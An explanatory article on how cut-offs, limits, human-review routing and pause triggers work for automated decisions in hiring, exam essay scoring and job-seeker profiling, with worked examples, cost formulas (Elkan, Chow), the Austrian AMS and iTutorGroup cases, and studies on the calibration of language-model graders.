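# Decision thresholds and automatic pause triggers for AI in education and employment

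## What cut-offs, limits and pause triggers are

Employers, schools and testing agencies use software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as which applicants a recruiter sees, what mark an essay receives, which exam-taker is suspected of cheating and which worker gets a poor rating. The organisation that runs the software can set numerical criteria in advance to keep those decisions within acceptable bounds. Some criteria decide one person's case, while others apply to the system's overall record and require an inquiry or a halt when that record gets bad enough.

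People often use "threshold" for both cut-offs and limits. A cut-off is the score at which an automated decision about one person changes, for example from "reject" to "advance". A limit is a bound, set in advance, on a measure of the whole system, such as its error rate or a difference between groups. No single applicant can notice when the system breaches a limit.

### Where such systems are in use

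Screening applicants is a major use of AI in employment. SHRM, a US human-resources association, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, and 27% said their organisations use AI in recruiting. That figure includes tasks such as writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews, though SHRM lists screening and matching résumés among the most common uses. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure: over 90% of US employers rely on hiring algorithms. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* restates this as 90% using "AI screening tools". The number comes from *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in 2020 about recruiting software that filters or ranks candidates. Such software may only apply a fixed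 rule, such as rejecting everyone with a gap in employment, so the 90% does not measure the use of AI.

Machines already score most school exam essays in some states. In New Jersey, an automated system scored about 90% of the essays on the 2025 state tests and high-school exit exams on its own, according to a state spokesperson in Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. For the new tests the state introduced in 2026, the vendor, Cambium Assessment, assumed humans would score 25% of the responses.

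Two other kinds of AI system used in education flag students. Exam-proctoring software analyses webcam video and computer activity during a remote exam and marks behaviour that may point to cheating. Dropout-prediction systems estimate each student's risk of leaving school, so that staff can offer help to those above a cut-off. Wrongly flagging a student for cheating can start a disciplinary case, while wrongly flagging one as a dropout risk may lead to unneeded tutoring.

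Employers also rate their current workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of firms used tools to evaluate workers, compared with 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Fewer firms, 14% across all six countries, used tools to sanction poor performance. Many of these tools, such as performance leaderboards, contain no AI, but a cut-off works the same way in them. Where ratings feed into dismissal decisions, a worker who falls below the cut-off can lose their job.

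### From score to fallback

The process begins with a model, a program that finds patterns in past examples and uses them to turn data about a new person into a score. Bommasani and colleagues analysed records from 2018 to 2022 from the vendor pymetrics, which had applicants play 12 or 16 short online games. For each client, pymetrics fitted a model to the game-play of at least 50 people already in the job, using random profiles from its database for comparison. The model then gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1. In essay scoring, the past examples are answers that humans have already marked. Large language models now supplement the older scoring engines, according to the Center for Assessment (2026), a US testing consultancy that recommends validating any system in live use against human ratings.

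A cut-off turns the score into a decision. At pymetrics the standard cut-off was 0.5, with "recommend" above it and "do not recommend" below. Some clients preferred several cut-offs, which sorted applicants into red, yellow and green or into five bands. On average, 41.8% of applications were labelled "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues treat that label as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications and no recruiter reads that many. However, they could not observe employers' final decisions.

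Ruth, an invented applicant, wants to be a shift supervisor at a warehouse. A model gives her a score of 0.43, and the employer's cut-off is 0.50, so the software marks her application "reject". Tomás, an invented seventh-grader, writes an essay for a state test on which the pass mark is 3 points out of 5. The scoring engine gives him 2.

Before either result takes effect, the software applies a routing rule. Routing means sending a single case to a human instead of letting the automated result stand. Ruth's employer routes every score between 0.45 and 0.55 to a recruiter, on the theory that the model is least reliable near the cut-off. Ruth scored 0.43, just below that range, so her rejection stands. The testing agency's engine estimates how likely a human is to agree with each score, and the agency routes the essays with the lowest estimates. Tomás's essay is one of them. A human scorer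 reads it without seeing the engine's score of 2 and gives it a 3, which becomes the final score.

Human scorers also get a randomly chosen tenth of all essays, whatever the engine's confidence. The agency needs this random check sample because the essays it routes for low confidence are the hard ones. If it checked only those, the engine would look less accurate than it is, and the agency would miss the engine's confident errors. Texas combines low-confidence routing and random sampling in much this way, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

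The monitor is the procedure that computes a measure of the whole system, rather than of one application or essay, from the decisions as they come in. Suppose that Ruth's employer has processed applications from 300 women and 300 men, and that 120 of the women and 165 of the men have advanced. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance, are hired or are otherwise selected, which here is 40% for women and 55% for men. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, in this case 40 divided by 55, or 0.73. The employer has set a limit that this ratio must not drop below 0.8, a figure it took from US guidance on employment discrimination, so the system has breached its limit.

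What happens next depends on whether the employer attached only an alarm to the limit or also a pause trigger. An alarm signals that the limit has been crossed, and somebody must still decide what to do about it. A pause trigger ties the alarm to a predefined halt, so automated decisions stop without anyone having to decide to stop them. Ruth's employer has a pause trigger, so the software stops screening and the fallback takes over. The fallback is the procedure for making decisions while the automated system is paused, and here it means that recruiters read the new applications themselves. The pause alone doesn't change the 315 rejections already on file, including Ruth's, so the employer should have settled whether recruiters would reopen them when it wrote the rule.

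The testing agency has only an alarm. Its monitor counts mismatches in the random check sample, which are essays that the engine passed and the human failed, or the other way round. The limit is 10%. One day there are 26 mismatches in 200 essays, or 13%, so the alarm goes to the testing director. She can halt the engine and have humans score everything, order a larger check, or let the engine continue and take responsibility for that decision.

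New Hampshire used such a fallback in 2024, though no alarm led to it. Humans scored that year's essays because the state had introduced new writing prompts that Cambium's engine had not been trained on (Gibson, 2024, *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*). The plan was to train the engine on the human scores before using it again.

### One person's case and the whole system

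A system can be within every limit and still be wrong about a particular person. If the testing agency's engine has a true mismatch rate of 8%, it is within its limit and the monitor raises no alert. But if the engine alone scores 100,000 essays, 8,000 students get the wrong pass or fail result. Routing and appeals, which deal with one essay at a time, have to protect individual students because the limit was not designed to.

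KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reported that human rescoring of the spring 2026 Texas reading tests raised more than 13,300 scores, 58% of which had originally come from the computer, and that the changes affected less than 0.5% of all open-ended responses. The share of responses changed is not the scoring engine's error rate, because humans rescored only a selection of the tests and any wrong scores among the rest stayed unchanged. Both the count and the share are accurate, but a state official and a parent will reasonably care about different ones.

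Conversely, every step in Ruth's case may have gone as planned: the model ran correctly, the cut-off was the one the employer had chosen, and her score was outside the routing band. Nothing in her file shows that women are advancing at 0.73 times the rate of men. A recruiter could review her application and 50 others like it, find each rejection defensible, and still miss the disparity, because it appears only when the rates for women and men are compared.

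"The whole system" also needs a definition, because the definition can determine whether a limit is breached. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the pymetrics recommendations, the selection rates were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 standard. When they took each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell short of the standard for Black applicants. The pooled figure averaged over jobs that different people had applied for. An organisation that sets a limit therefore has to say whether the monitor will pool decisions by job, employer or vendor or, in an exam, by question or grade.

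### False alarms and missed breaches

The testing director with 26 mismatches in 200 essays does not yet know whether her engine has a problem, because results vary by chance from sample to sample. A false alarm occurs when the system is within its limits, and a missed breach occurs when it exceeds a limit without triggering an alarm.

How often each occurs can be calculated. Suppose the engine's true mismatch rate is 8% on a good day, which is within the 10% limit, and 13% on a bad day. The agency checks 200 essays and must choose how many mismatches set off the alarm. The obvious choice is 21, the lowest count above 10% of the essays.

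| Alarm goes off at | False alarm, when the true rate is 8% | Missed breach, when the true rate is 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 21 or more mismatches in 200 essays | 12% | 12% |
| 25 or more mismatches in 200 essays | 2% | 39% |
| 81 or more mismatches in 800 essays | 2% | under 1% |

With the alarm set at 21 mismatches, one good day in eight triggers a false alarm, which is a lot if each one stops the scoring of a state's exams. Raising the alarm to 25 nearly eliminates false alarms, but almost four bad days in ten then go unnoticed, because counts from 21 to 24 no longer trigger it and bad days produce those counts more often than good days do. With the same data, moving the alarm reduces one error only by increasing the other, since a good day and a bad day can both yield 23 mismatches and any rule must treat them alike. Reducing both errors requires more data. With 800 essays both become rare,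 but people have to read four times as much.

The hiring data contain the same trade-off. Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 positions for a shortfall among Black applicants, requiring both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a difference too large to attribute easily to chance. Both conditions were met in 136 positions, or 17.6%. Some positions will fail by chance when so many are tested, so they applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence and aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. About 82 positions remained, the 10.6% given above. Of the 54 that dropped out, some were presumably false alarms and others real shortfalls with too few applicants to prove it, but the data can't be used to tell them apart. Bommasani and colleagues use the shorter list for their main results but note that the longer one may matter just as much to a regulator choosing whom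 to investigate. A regulator who only opens an inquiry can tolerate more false alarms than an employer whose pause trigger stops hiring.

### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the people assessed, or in how their data relate to the outcome, that makes earlier test results unreliable. Because of drift, a model that a vendor tested thoroughly before launch and found well within every limit can breach one a year later.

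Hiring is a likely example of a change in the people being assessed. Companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level positions as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI, partly because AI tools have made applying so easy. The larger pool probably has a different mix of skills and backgrounds, so a selection rate or error rate measured on 2022 applicants may not hold for it.

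New Hampshire's new prompts changed the relation between data and outcome. Some required a story where earlier ones had required an argument, and the features of a text that go with a high mark for persuasion may not go with a high mark for narrative, even if the children are just as able as the year before. The state could anticipate this change because it had commissioned the prompts. An employer gets no such notice when applicants start to prepare differently or when the job shifts away from what the 50 model employees were doing. It can find out only by continuing to measure after launch, on current cases and against outcomes that do not come from the model.

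## Setting the cut-off for a single decision

Ruth was rejected because her score of 0.43 was below her employer's cut-off of 0.50. An organisation can base a cut-off on the consequences of wrong decisions, the number of people it has room for, or experts' views on minimum competence. It can also adopt a vendor's default, such as the 0.5 that pymetrics used.

### The costs of wrong decisions

An employer that screens applicants can advance somebody unsuitable, which is a false positive, or reject somebody suitable, which is a false negative. Let c_FP and c_FN be the costs of these two errors, let correct decisions cost nothing, and let p be the probability that an applicant is suitable. Advancing her is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Rejecting her is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × c_FN. The employer does at least as well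 by advancing her when

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

and solving for p gives the rule

advance if p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general form, which also allows correct decisions to have costs or benefits.

Suppose wrongly rejecting an applicant costs three times as much as wrongly advancing one. Then c_FP is 1, c_FN is 3, and the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. At that probability, both choices have an expected cost of 0.75. If Ruth's 0.43 is a true probability, advancing her has an expected cost of 0.57 and rejecting her 1.29, so the employer should advance her even though she is more likely unsuitable than suitable. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment, even though it is probably legitimate, because a fraud of that size would cost so much.

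The formula also works in reverse, from a cut-off to the relative harm of the two errors. A cut-off of 0.50 is right only if both errors are equally harmful, so Ruth's employer has in effect assumed that they are, whether or not anybody discussed it.

The ratio of the costs is easy to confuse with the cut-off. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a programming library for machine learning, uses costs of 1 and 5. It gives the theoretical cut-off as 1/5 and cites Elkan, but his formula gives 1/6. Double counting causes a larger error. An employer might enter a missed good hire as a cost of 3 and a successful hire as a gain of 3, which counts the same benefit twice. The cut-off would then drop from 0.25 to 0.14. To avoid this, Elkan recommends measuring every gain and loss from one baseline, the position before the decision.

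Somebody also has to set the costs. Ruth's employer has plenty of other applicants, so losing one suitable supervisor may be only half as bad for it as a wasted interview. With c_FP at 1 and c_FN at 0.5, the cut-off is 0.67. But Ruth loses a job she could have done if she is wrongly rejected, whereas being wrongly advanced would take up an afternoon. If her loss brings c_FN up to 3, the cut-off is 0.25 again. With the same model and evidence, Ruth is therefore rejected when only the employer's costs count and advanced when hers count too.

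No formula can determine whose losses to include. A private employer may weigh its own losses within the law, but it has no obvious standing to decide what a lost job is worth to Ruth. A public agency has a better claim to weigh both sides' losses because it answers to elected politicians, and for the same reason it should publish the weights it uses.

### Probabilities that mean what they say

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. If a model is calibrated, about a quarter of the applicants who score 0.25, for example, turn out to be suitable. Many models rank people well without meeting this standard. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of model, tend to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while still putting cases in the right order. He recommends using data to find which score corresponds to the desired probability and putting the cut-off there. This is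 difficult in hiring because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can check calibration only above its own cut-off.

Calibration also depends on the applicant pool. Suppose the vendor fitted Ruth's model to data in which half the people were suitable, but only a fifth of the real applicants are. The odds of suitability are 1:1 in the data and 1:4 among the applicants, so the employer must divide each applicant's odds by four. Ruth's probability of 0.43 corresponds to odds of 0.75. Dividing by four gives odds of 0.19, or a probability of 0.16, which is below even the cut-off of 0.25.

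Elkan proves that this correction is exact if only the share of suitable people has changed. Within each group, suitable and unsuitable, the people in the new pool must resemble those in the old one. That assumption could easily fail if many applicants start writing their applications with AI, and the employer would then need new outcome data.

### Room for only so many

An employer with time for 200 interviews may set its cut-off without weighing how bad each kind of error would be. If 2,400 people apply, about the average number per position in the pymetrics data, it ranks them by score and interviews the top 200. The cut-off is the 200th applicant's score. This method works even if the model is badly calibrated, as long as it ranks applicants correctly.

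Being inside or outside the top 200 does not show whether an applicant is suitable. If 600 applicants are suitable, the employer turns away at least 400 of them even with a perfect model. If only 50 are suitable, at least 150 of the interviews are with unsuitable people.

Each person's result also depends on who else applied. With 7,200 applicants of the same mix, the employer would advance 2.8% of them instead of 8.3%, and someone who scored better than 95% of the others would be rejected instead of interviewed. Employers that screen applications as they arrive don't have the full ranking, so they have to use an earlier pool to estimate which cut-off 200 people will pass. If the new pool is three times as large, 600 will pass it.

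An employer can compare the cut-off set by its interview capacity with the one that its costs imply. If the 200th applicant scored 0.60 and the cost rule gives 0.25, the employer is rejecting applicants worth interviewing because it has too few interviewers. Hiring another recruiter might help those applicants more than improving the model would.

### Experts' judgement of minimum competence

A pass mark in an exam is supposed to show that a candidate knows enough, regardless of how many other candidates do. Exam bodies therefore often ask experts where to set it. In the Angoff method, based on a 1971 proposal by the American psychologist William Angoff, a panel of teachers or practitioners first agrees on a description of a candidate who is only just competent. Each panellist then estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer each question correctly. On a five-question test,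 one panellist might estimate 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. These add up to 3.1, the score she expects from a borderline candidate. The average of the panellists' totals becomes the recommended pass mark.

The method assumes that experts can picture the borderline candidate and predict how that person would do. Experts often misjudge how hard a question is, so organisers commonly show them real results between rounds and let them revise their estimates. Even then, a different panel could recommend a different mark.

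New Jersey used a related method in 2026, when its old pass marks no longer applied because the state tests had moved to an adaptive format. Adaptive tests adjust the questions to each student's ability. *2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Standard Setting* (Schiff and Boczany, 2026) sets out the steps for the state's education department. Staff and the vendor, Cambium, draft descriptions of what students at each performance level know and can do, and committees of teachers revise them. Analysts use students' actual answers from that spring to arrange the questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest, so the panels that recommend the cut points don't have to guess how difficult each question is. These panels of teachers meet for two or three days and match the questions to the performance levels, first individually and then after discussing them and looking at the data, until they converge on recommended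 cut points.

Any pass mark of this kind depends on scoring staying as strict as it was when the panel met. If an engine later scores essays half a point lower than the earlier scorers would have, more students fail even though the pass mark hasn't changed.

### Measurement error near the cut-off

A score is based on one sample of what someone can do. Tomás would have written a better or worse essay on another day or on another topic. In test theory, the average score over many such repetitions is called the true score, and the typical distance of a single score from it is the standard error of measurement. Running the software again on the same essay won't reveal this error, since the same input usually produces the same score.

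If the errors follow a normal distribution, anyone can work out how often a person who deserves to pass will fail.

| True score | Chance of a result below the cut-off |
|---|---|
| exactly at the cut-off | 50% |
| half a standard error above | 31% |
| one standard error above | 16% |
| two standard errors above | 2% |

On a test with a pass mark of 60 and a standard error of 4, a student with a true score of 64 fails about one time in six. Lowering the pass mark to 56 would cut her risk to 2%, but a student with a true score of 56 would then pass half the time instead of 16% of the time. A free retake has a similar effect. If the errors on the two attempts are independent, the first student fails both only 2.5% of the time, and the second passes at least one 29% of the time. Only a more precise test, usually a longer one, helps the first student without also helping the second.

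Exam boards and employers can also send cases near the cut-off to a human scorer, but some scorers will raise a result just enough to clear the cut-off.

### Austria's job-chance bands

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), planned to use two cut-offs to sort job seekers into three groups. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) describe the model, which their firm developed, in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*. It estimates a person's chance of finding unsubsidised work from characteristics such as sex, age group, citizenship, education, health, employment history and the regional labour market. People with more than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work in the next seven months form the high group. People with less than a 25% chance of 180 days' work in the next two years form the low group, and everyone else is in the middle group.

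The label mattered because AMS planned to concentrate its spending on the middle group. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that AMS expected the high group to find work without much help and planned to send the low group to an outside institution. A difference of one percentage point could therefore determine whether someone got full support.

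The published reasons for the two cut-offs, 66% and 25%, conflict, as Allhutter and colleagues point out. Holl and colleagues describe choosing the cut-off that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people who found work for whom the model had predicted this correctly, and specificity is the same share for people who did not find work. Adding the two gives a percentage point of each equal weight, however much harm each kind of error does. By contrast, AMS (2019) explained in *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus*, a letter to the national equal-treatment ombud, that it had chosen the cut-offs so that about 80% of predictions for the high group and 85% of those for the low group would come true. Predictions were less reliable towards the middle of the scale, and AMS wanted its errors to favour the middle group. AMS gave another reason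 in a short briefing on how to explain the system to clients: using outside advisers for the low group would free staff time for the middle group and for placing people in jobs.

None of these reasons is based on how bad each kind of mistake is, but Elkan's formula shows how the mistakes would have to compare for the cut-offs to be justified. The 66% cut-off is right if wrongly placing someone in the high group is about twice as bad as wrongly leaving someone out of it. The 25% cut-off is right if wrongly labelling someone "low" is three times as bad as failing to label someone "low" who should be.

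Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, explain why the service and the job seeker would choose different cut-offs. The service loses money when it supports someone who would have found work anyway, while the job seeker is worse off when the service withholds support they needed. They note that a cut-off of 0.66 protects job seekers better than the usual 0.5, because fewer people are put in the high group by mistake.

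Achterhold and colleagues also tested the model for young adults, which they rebuilt from published coefficients. Their data covered 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014, and they kept 30% of them for the test. At the 0.66 cut-off, the model misclassified about a third of the test group. Only half of the people it placed in the high group had found the required 90 days' work, but at least two thirds should have if its probabilities were calibrated. "Half" is a rough figure because the published rates imply that the high group contained only about 20 people, though results on the full data were similar. The model also placed 85% of those who did find work in the middle group, where they would have received support that they may not have needed.

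A more basic question is whether the cut-off should be based on a person's chance of finding work at all. AMS reasoned that expensive programmes do little for people with poor prospects. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, a study for Vienna's Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation. They worked out which group each job seeker from 2014 to 2017 would have been in, compared people who had joined a programme with similar people who had not, and followed both for up to five years.

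Hiring subsidies and subsidised employment projects raised later employment more in the low group than in the middle one. Training raised it by more percentage points in the middle group but by a larger proportion in the low group. Eppel and colleagues suggest that AMS may have looked at how many participants had jobs afterwards. That number is higher in the middle group, but it would have been higher there without any programme. The comparison matches people by recorded characteristics, so it cannot rule out hidden differences between them. Still, it undermines the argument for the 25% cut-off more seriously than any error rate could, because even a perfect forecast of who will find work doesn't identify who benefits from help.

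AMS never introduced the system nationwide. Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020. According to Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, a court annulled the ban more than five years later because advisers still made the decision and could override the score. By then AMS had deleted the data and given up the project, as VOL.AT reported in *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

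### Wisconsin's risk scores and iTutorGroup's age limits

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools scores that estimated the dropout risk of each pupil in grades 6 to 9. Its Dropout Early Warning System computed each score from more than 40 pieces of information about the pupil. The department claimed the predictions could lead to critical interventions, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave schools no guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what schools did in response.

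Under those conditions nobody can justify a cut-off for "high risk". A false positive wastes a few hours of tutoring if the school responds with tutoring, but does much more harm if teachers respond by expecting less of the child. Setting the cut-off by capacity requires knowing how many places a programme has, and the state had not specified a programme. The people who receive the scores can also undermine a careful weighting of the harm from each kind of error. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that officials may ignore predictions altogether if they disagree with the social preferences built into the predictions.

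The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, alleged in a 2022 lawsuit that the online tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed age cut-offs into its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The commission said the software had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. According to the lawsuit, one of them applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle the case.

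The software did not need to predict anything to do this. According to the Commission, it did what its programmers had told it to do. The cost of errors, a shortage of places and minimum competence do not explain why a man of 57 may teach English online but a woman of the same age may not.

### Different cut-offs for different groups

iTutorGroup's alleged rule was harsher on women. People who propose group-specific cut-offs today usually want to correct for a score that serves one group badly. Suppose that women who score 0.43 turn out to be suitable as often as men who score 0.50. A common cut-off of 0.50 then demands more of women, and an employer could hold everybody to the same probability only by using two different scores. The cost rule would recommend exactly that, provided the employer has enough data to establish the difference.

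A more ambitious proposal is to equalise error rates between the groups. Even when a model's probabilities are accurate for both groups, it can wrongly reject suitable members of one group more often because the two groups' scores are spread differently. Equalising the error rates then generally requires a different probability cut-off for each group.

Achterhold and colleagues tried this on the Austrian model. At the common cut-off of 0.66, the share of people placed in the high group by mistake was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men, so women were more likely to lose support they needed. Setting a separate cut-off for each sex reduced the gap to 4 points. But among all job seekers without work, the share wrongly placed in the high group rose from 7% to 11%, and the share of correct labels in that group fell from 50% to 38%. These figures are uncertain because the high group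 was so small, but they illustrate a real objection, which is that making error rates more equal between the sexes may increase the total number of people who suffer an error.

The other objection is that separate cut-offs can be unfair to individual men or women. If an employer advances a man with a probability of 0.40 and rejects a woman with 0.45, it has treated the more promising applicant worse because of her sex, and balanced statistics for the two groups don't justify that. The objection is weaker when the separate cut-offs only correct a miscalibrated score, because everyone then has to meet the same probability. It still applies, though, because the employer has to know each applicant's sex before deciding.

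In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race norming", in which public employment offices reported applicants' results on a government aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group. The ban has no exception for adjustments that would make a test more accurate. It is debatable whether it applies when a vendor alters its model before anyone has a score.

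An employer may still choose a different cut-off for everyone, and the choice affects the gap between groups. Suppose that scores in two equally large groups follow normal curves with the same spread, and that one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. A cut-off one standard deviation above the higher average advances 16% of the higher-scoring group and 7% of the other, an impact ratio of 0.42. A cut-off at the higher average advances 50% and 31%, a ratio of 0.62. A cut-off one standard deviation below the higher average advances 84% and 69%, and the ratio of 0.82 satisfies the four-fifths rule. This lowest cut-off also gives the employer nearly seven times as many people to interview as the highest.

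## Sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer

Ruth's rejection took effect because her score of 0.43 was just below the band of 0.45 to 0.55 that her employer sends to a recruiter. Whether that band is wide enough depends on what a review costs and how often the recruiter would do better than the model.

To route a case, the software computes a probability for each possible result and takes the highest one as its confidence. Ruth's 0.43 is the probability that she is suitable, which leaves 0.57 for "unsuitable", so the confidence in her rejection is 0.57. If the confidence is below a set cut-off, the case joins a queue and a recruiter decides; otherwise the automated result stands. A careful employer stores both the model's result and the recruiter's, because otherwise it can't tell later whether the reviews changed anything.

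### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow published the standard rule for choosing the confidence cut-off in 1970. Let a wrong decision cost 1, a correct one cost nothing and a review cost d, and let p_max be the highest class probability. Letting the automated result stand has an expected cost of 1 − p_max, so a review is cheaper when

1 − p_max > d, or p_max < 1 − d.

If five reviews cost as much as one error, d is 0.2 and every case with a confidence below 0.8 goes to a human. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value in its example of a yes-or-no decision, where a case goes to review if the probability of "yes" is between 0.2 and 0.8. Ruth's probability is well inside that range. Rejecting her automatically has an expected cost of 0.43, more than twice the cost of a review.

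Her employer's narrower band implies a different d. The employer routes only cases with a confidence of 0.55 or less, which is right if d is 0.45, meaning that a recruiter's review of one application costs nearly half as much as a wrong decision. If d were 0.5 or more, the rule would never route a yes-or-no decision, because even a random guess is wrong only half the time.

Chow's rule in this form treats both errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that wrongly rejecting someone carries a loss of 3 and wrongly advancing someone a loss of 1, as in the earlier example, and that a review still carries a loss of 0.2. If p is the probability that the applicant is suitable, the expected loss is 3p for rejecting her and 1 − p for advancing her. Automatic rejection then has the lowest expected loss only when p is below about 0.07, and automatic advancement only when p is above 0.8. Applicants between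 these values go to a reviewer, and this range extends much further above the cut-off of 0.25 than below it.

A band this wide might include most of the applicants for a position. If reviewers have time for only 200 cases, the employer should send them the applicants for whom the automated decision has the highest expected cost. This has the same effect as raising d until only 200 applicants remain in the band.

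The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the rule requires only knowing whether a probability is above or below 1 − d. If d is 0.2, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. But if a model reports 0.95 for cases it gets right only 70% of the time, those cases won't be sent to a human reviewer when they should be.

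### Learned deferral

Reviewers make mistakes too. If a recruiter gets 15% of the doubtful cases wrong, the expected loss from sending her a case is 0.2 for her time plus 0.15 for her errors, and the confidence cut-off drops from 0.8 to 0.65. A single error rate is still crude, because some cases are harder for people than others, and these are not always the cases that a model finds hard.

Learned deferral estimates the human's accuracy case by case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train a classifier to predict the result and a "rejector" to decide whether the classifier or the expert should handle the case. Training requires cases with known answers and a record of what the expert decided. Each wrong decision counts as one error, whether the classifier or the expert made it. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*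 (2026), the best possible rule under that count is to defer when the human's probability of being right is at least as high as the model's highest class probability.

The two rules can disagree, as three invented essays show.

| Essay | Engine's confidence | Chance that the human is right | Chow's rule, d = 0.2 | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.95 | human | human |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | human | engine |
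| C | 0.92 | 0.97 | engine | human |

Essay B stays with the engine because the human would probably do worse. Essay C goes to the human even though the engine is confident, which makes sense only if the human's time doesn't matter. Subtracting 0.2 from the human's chance of being right, to account for that time, keeps C with the engine and sends only A to the human.

To use this method, an employer needs to know which past decisions were right, but it doesn't know this for the applicants it rejected. Exam boards usually treat another human's mark as the right answer, so their reviewers may look more accurate than they are because they share the habits of the people whose marks they are compared with. Estimates of reviewers' accuracy can also go out of date when reviewers gain experience, get tired or leave. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* addresses this problem.

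An organisation with several reviewers must also decide who gets each case, given that each reviewer can only take so many. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) covers the common situation where only one person has judged each past case. A separate model for each reviewer might have too little data, so the method fits one model for the whole team, with the reviewer's identity as an input.

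### How confident language-model graders are

Testing companies used confidence estimates to decide which essays to send to human scorers long before large language models. According to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), the Intelligent Essay Assessor, an older scoring engine, estimates how confidently it can score a response and sends low-confidence ones to humans. Developers commonly set the confidence cut-off using answers that humans have already marked. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes one such system, whose designers chose the cut-off on a development set to limit errors among the automated scores.

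Developers using a language model must first decide how to measure its confidence. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared three options on seven models in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* Each model judged, yes or no, whether a student's answer met one item of a marking scheme. In the first method, the model also output a confidence from 1 to 10. In the second, the researchers ran the model five times and took the share of runs that agreed with the majority. The third used the probability the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no". The students' answers came from three collections, one of long chemistry answers and two of short answers on science and electronics.

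The self-reported number came closest to the model's actual accuracy, with an average gap of about 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for the five runs and 24 for the word probability. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* cites an earlier benchmark in which signals from inside the model outperformed stated confidence. That benchmark covered small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the best method may depend on the model. A school would have to compare the methods on its own marked answers.

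All three methods gave numbers bunched near the top of the scale. For the self-reported and word-probability methods together, 86% of the confidences were above 0.8, although the models got roughly a quarter of the verdicts wrong. A school that applied Chow's rule directly to these numbers, with d at 0.2, would review at most 14% of the answers and miss many of the errors. The five runs were unanimous 89.5% of the time, so a school using that method could send about a tenth of the answers to humans or all of them, but not a fifth. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues therefore advise setting the cut-off based on the scores a particular model produces, instead of choosing a number that sounds reasonable.

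They also worked out how much marking a school could automate if it capped the error rate among the automated verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the best-calibrated confidence and marked 79% of the short science answers correctly. It could mark about 20% of those answers with errors capped at 10%, and 11.5% with errors capped at 5%. The highest share any model could mark at the 5% cap was 19.5%. The four larger models could mark less than 4% of the long chemistry answers on average, even at the 10% cap.

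These shares are low because confidence only weakly separates right verdicts from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict from GPT-OSS-120B, the right one has the higher confidence about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The largest models in the comparison ran on four graphics cards, so bigger commercial systems may do better.

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, automated a larger share by first training a model on past answers from the kind of exam it would grade. The trained model was badly overconfident, with confidence near 99% even on wrong grades. They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With two possible grades and a constant of 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%, and the predicted grade stays the same. They chose the constant that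 brought confidence closest to accuracy on human-marked answers held out of training.

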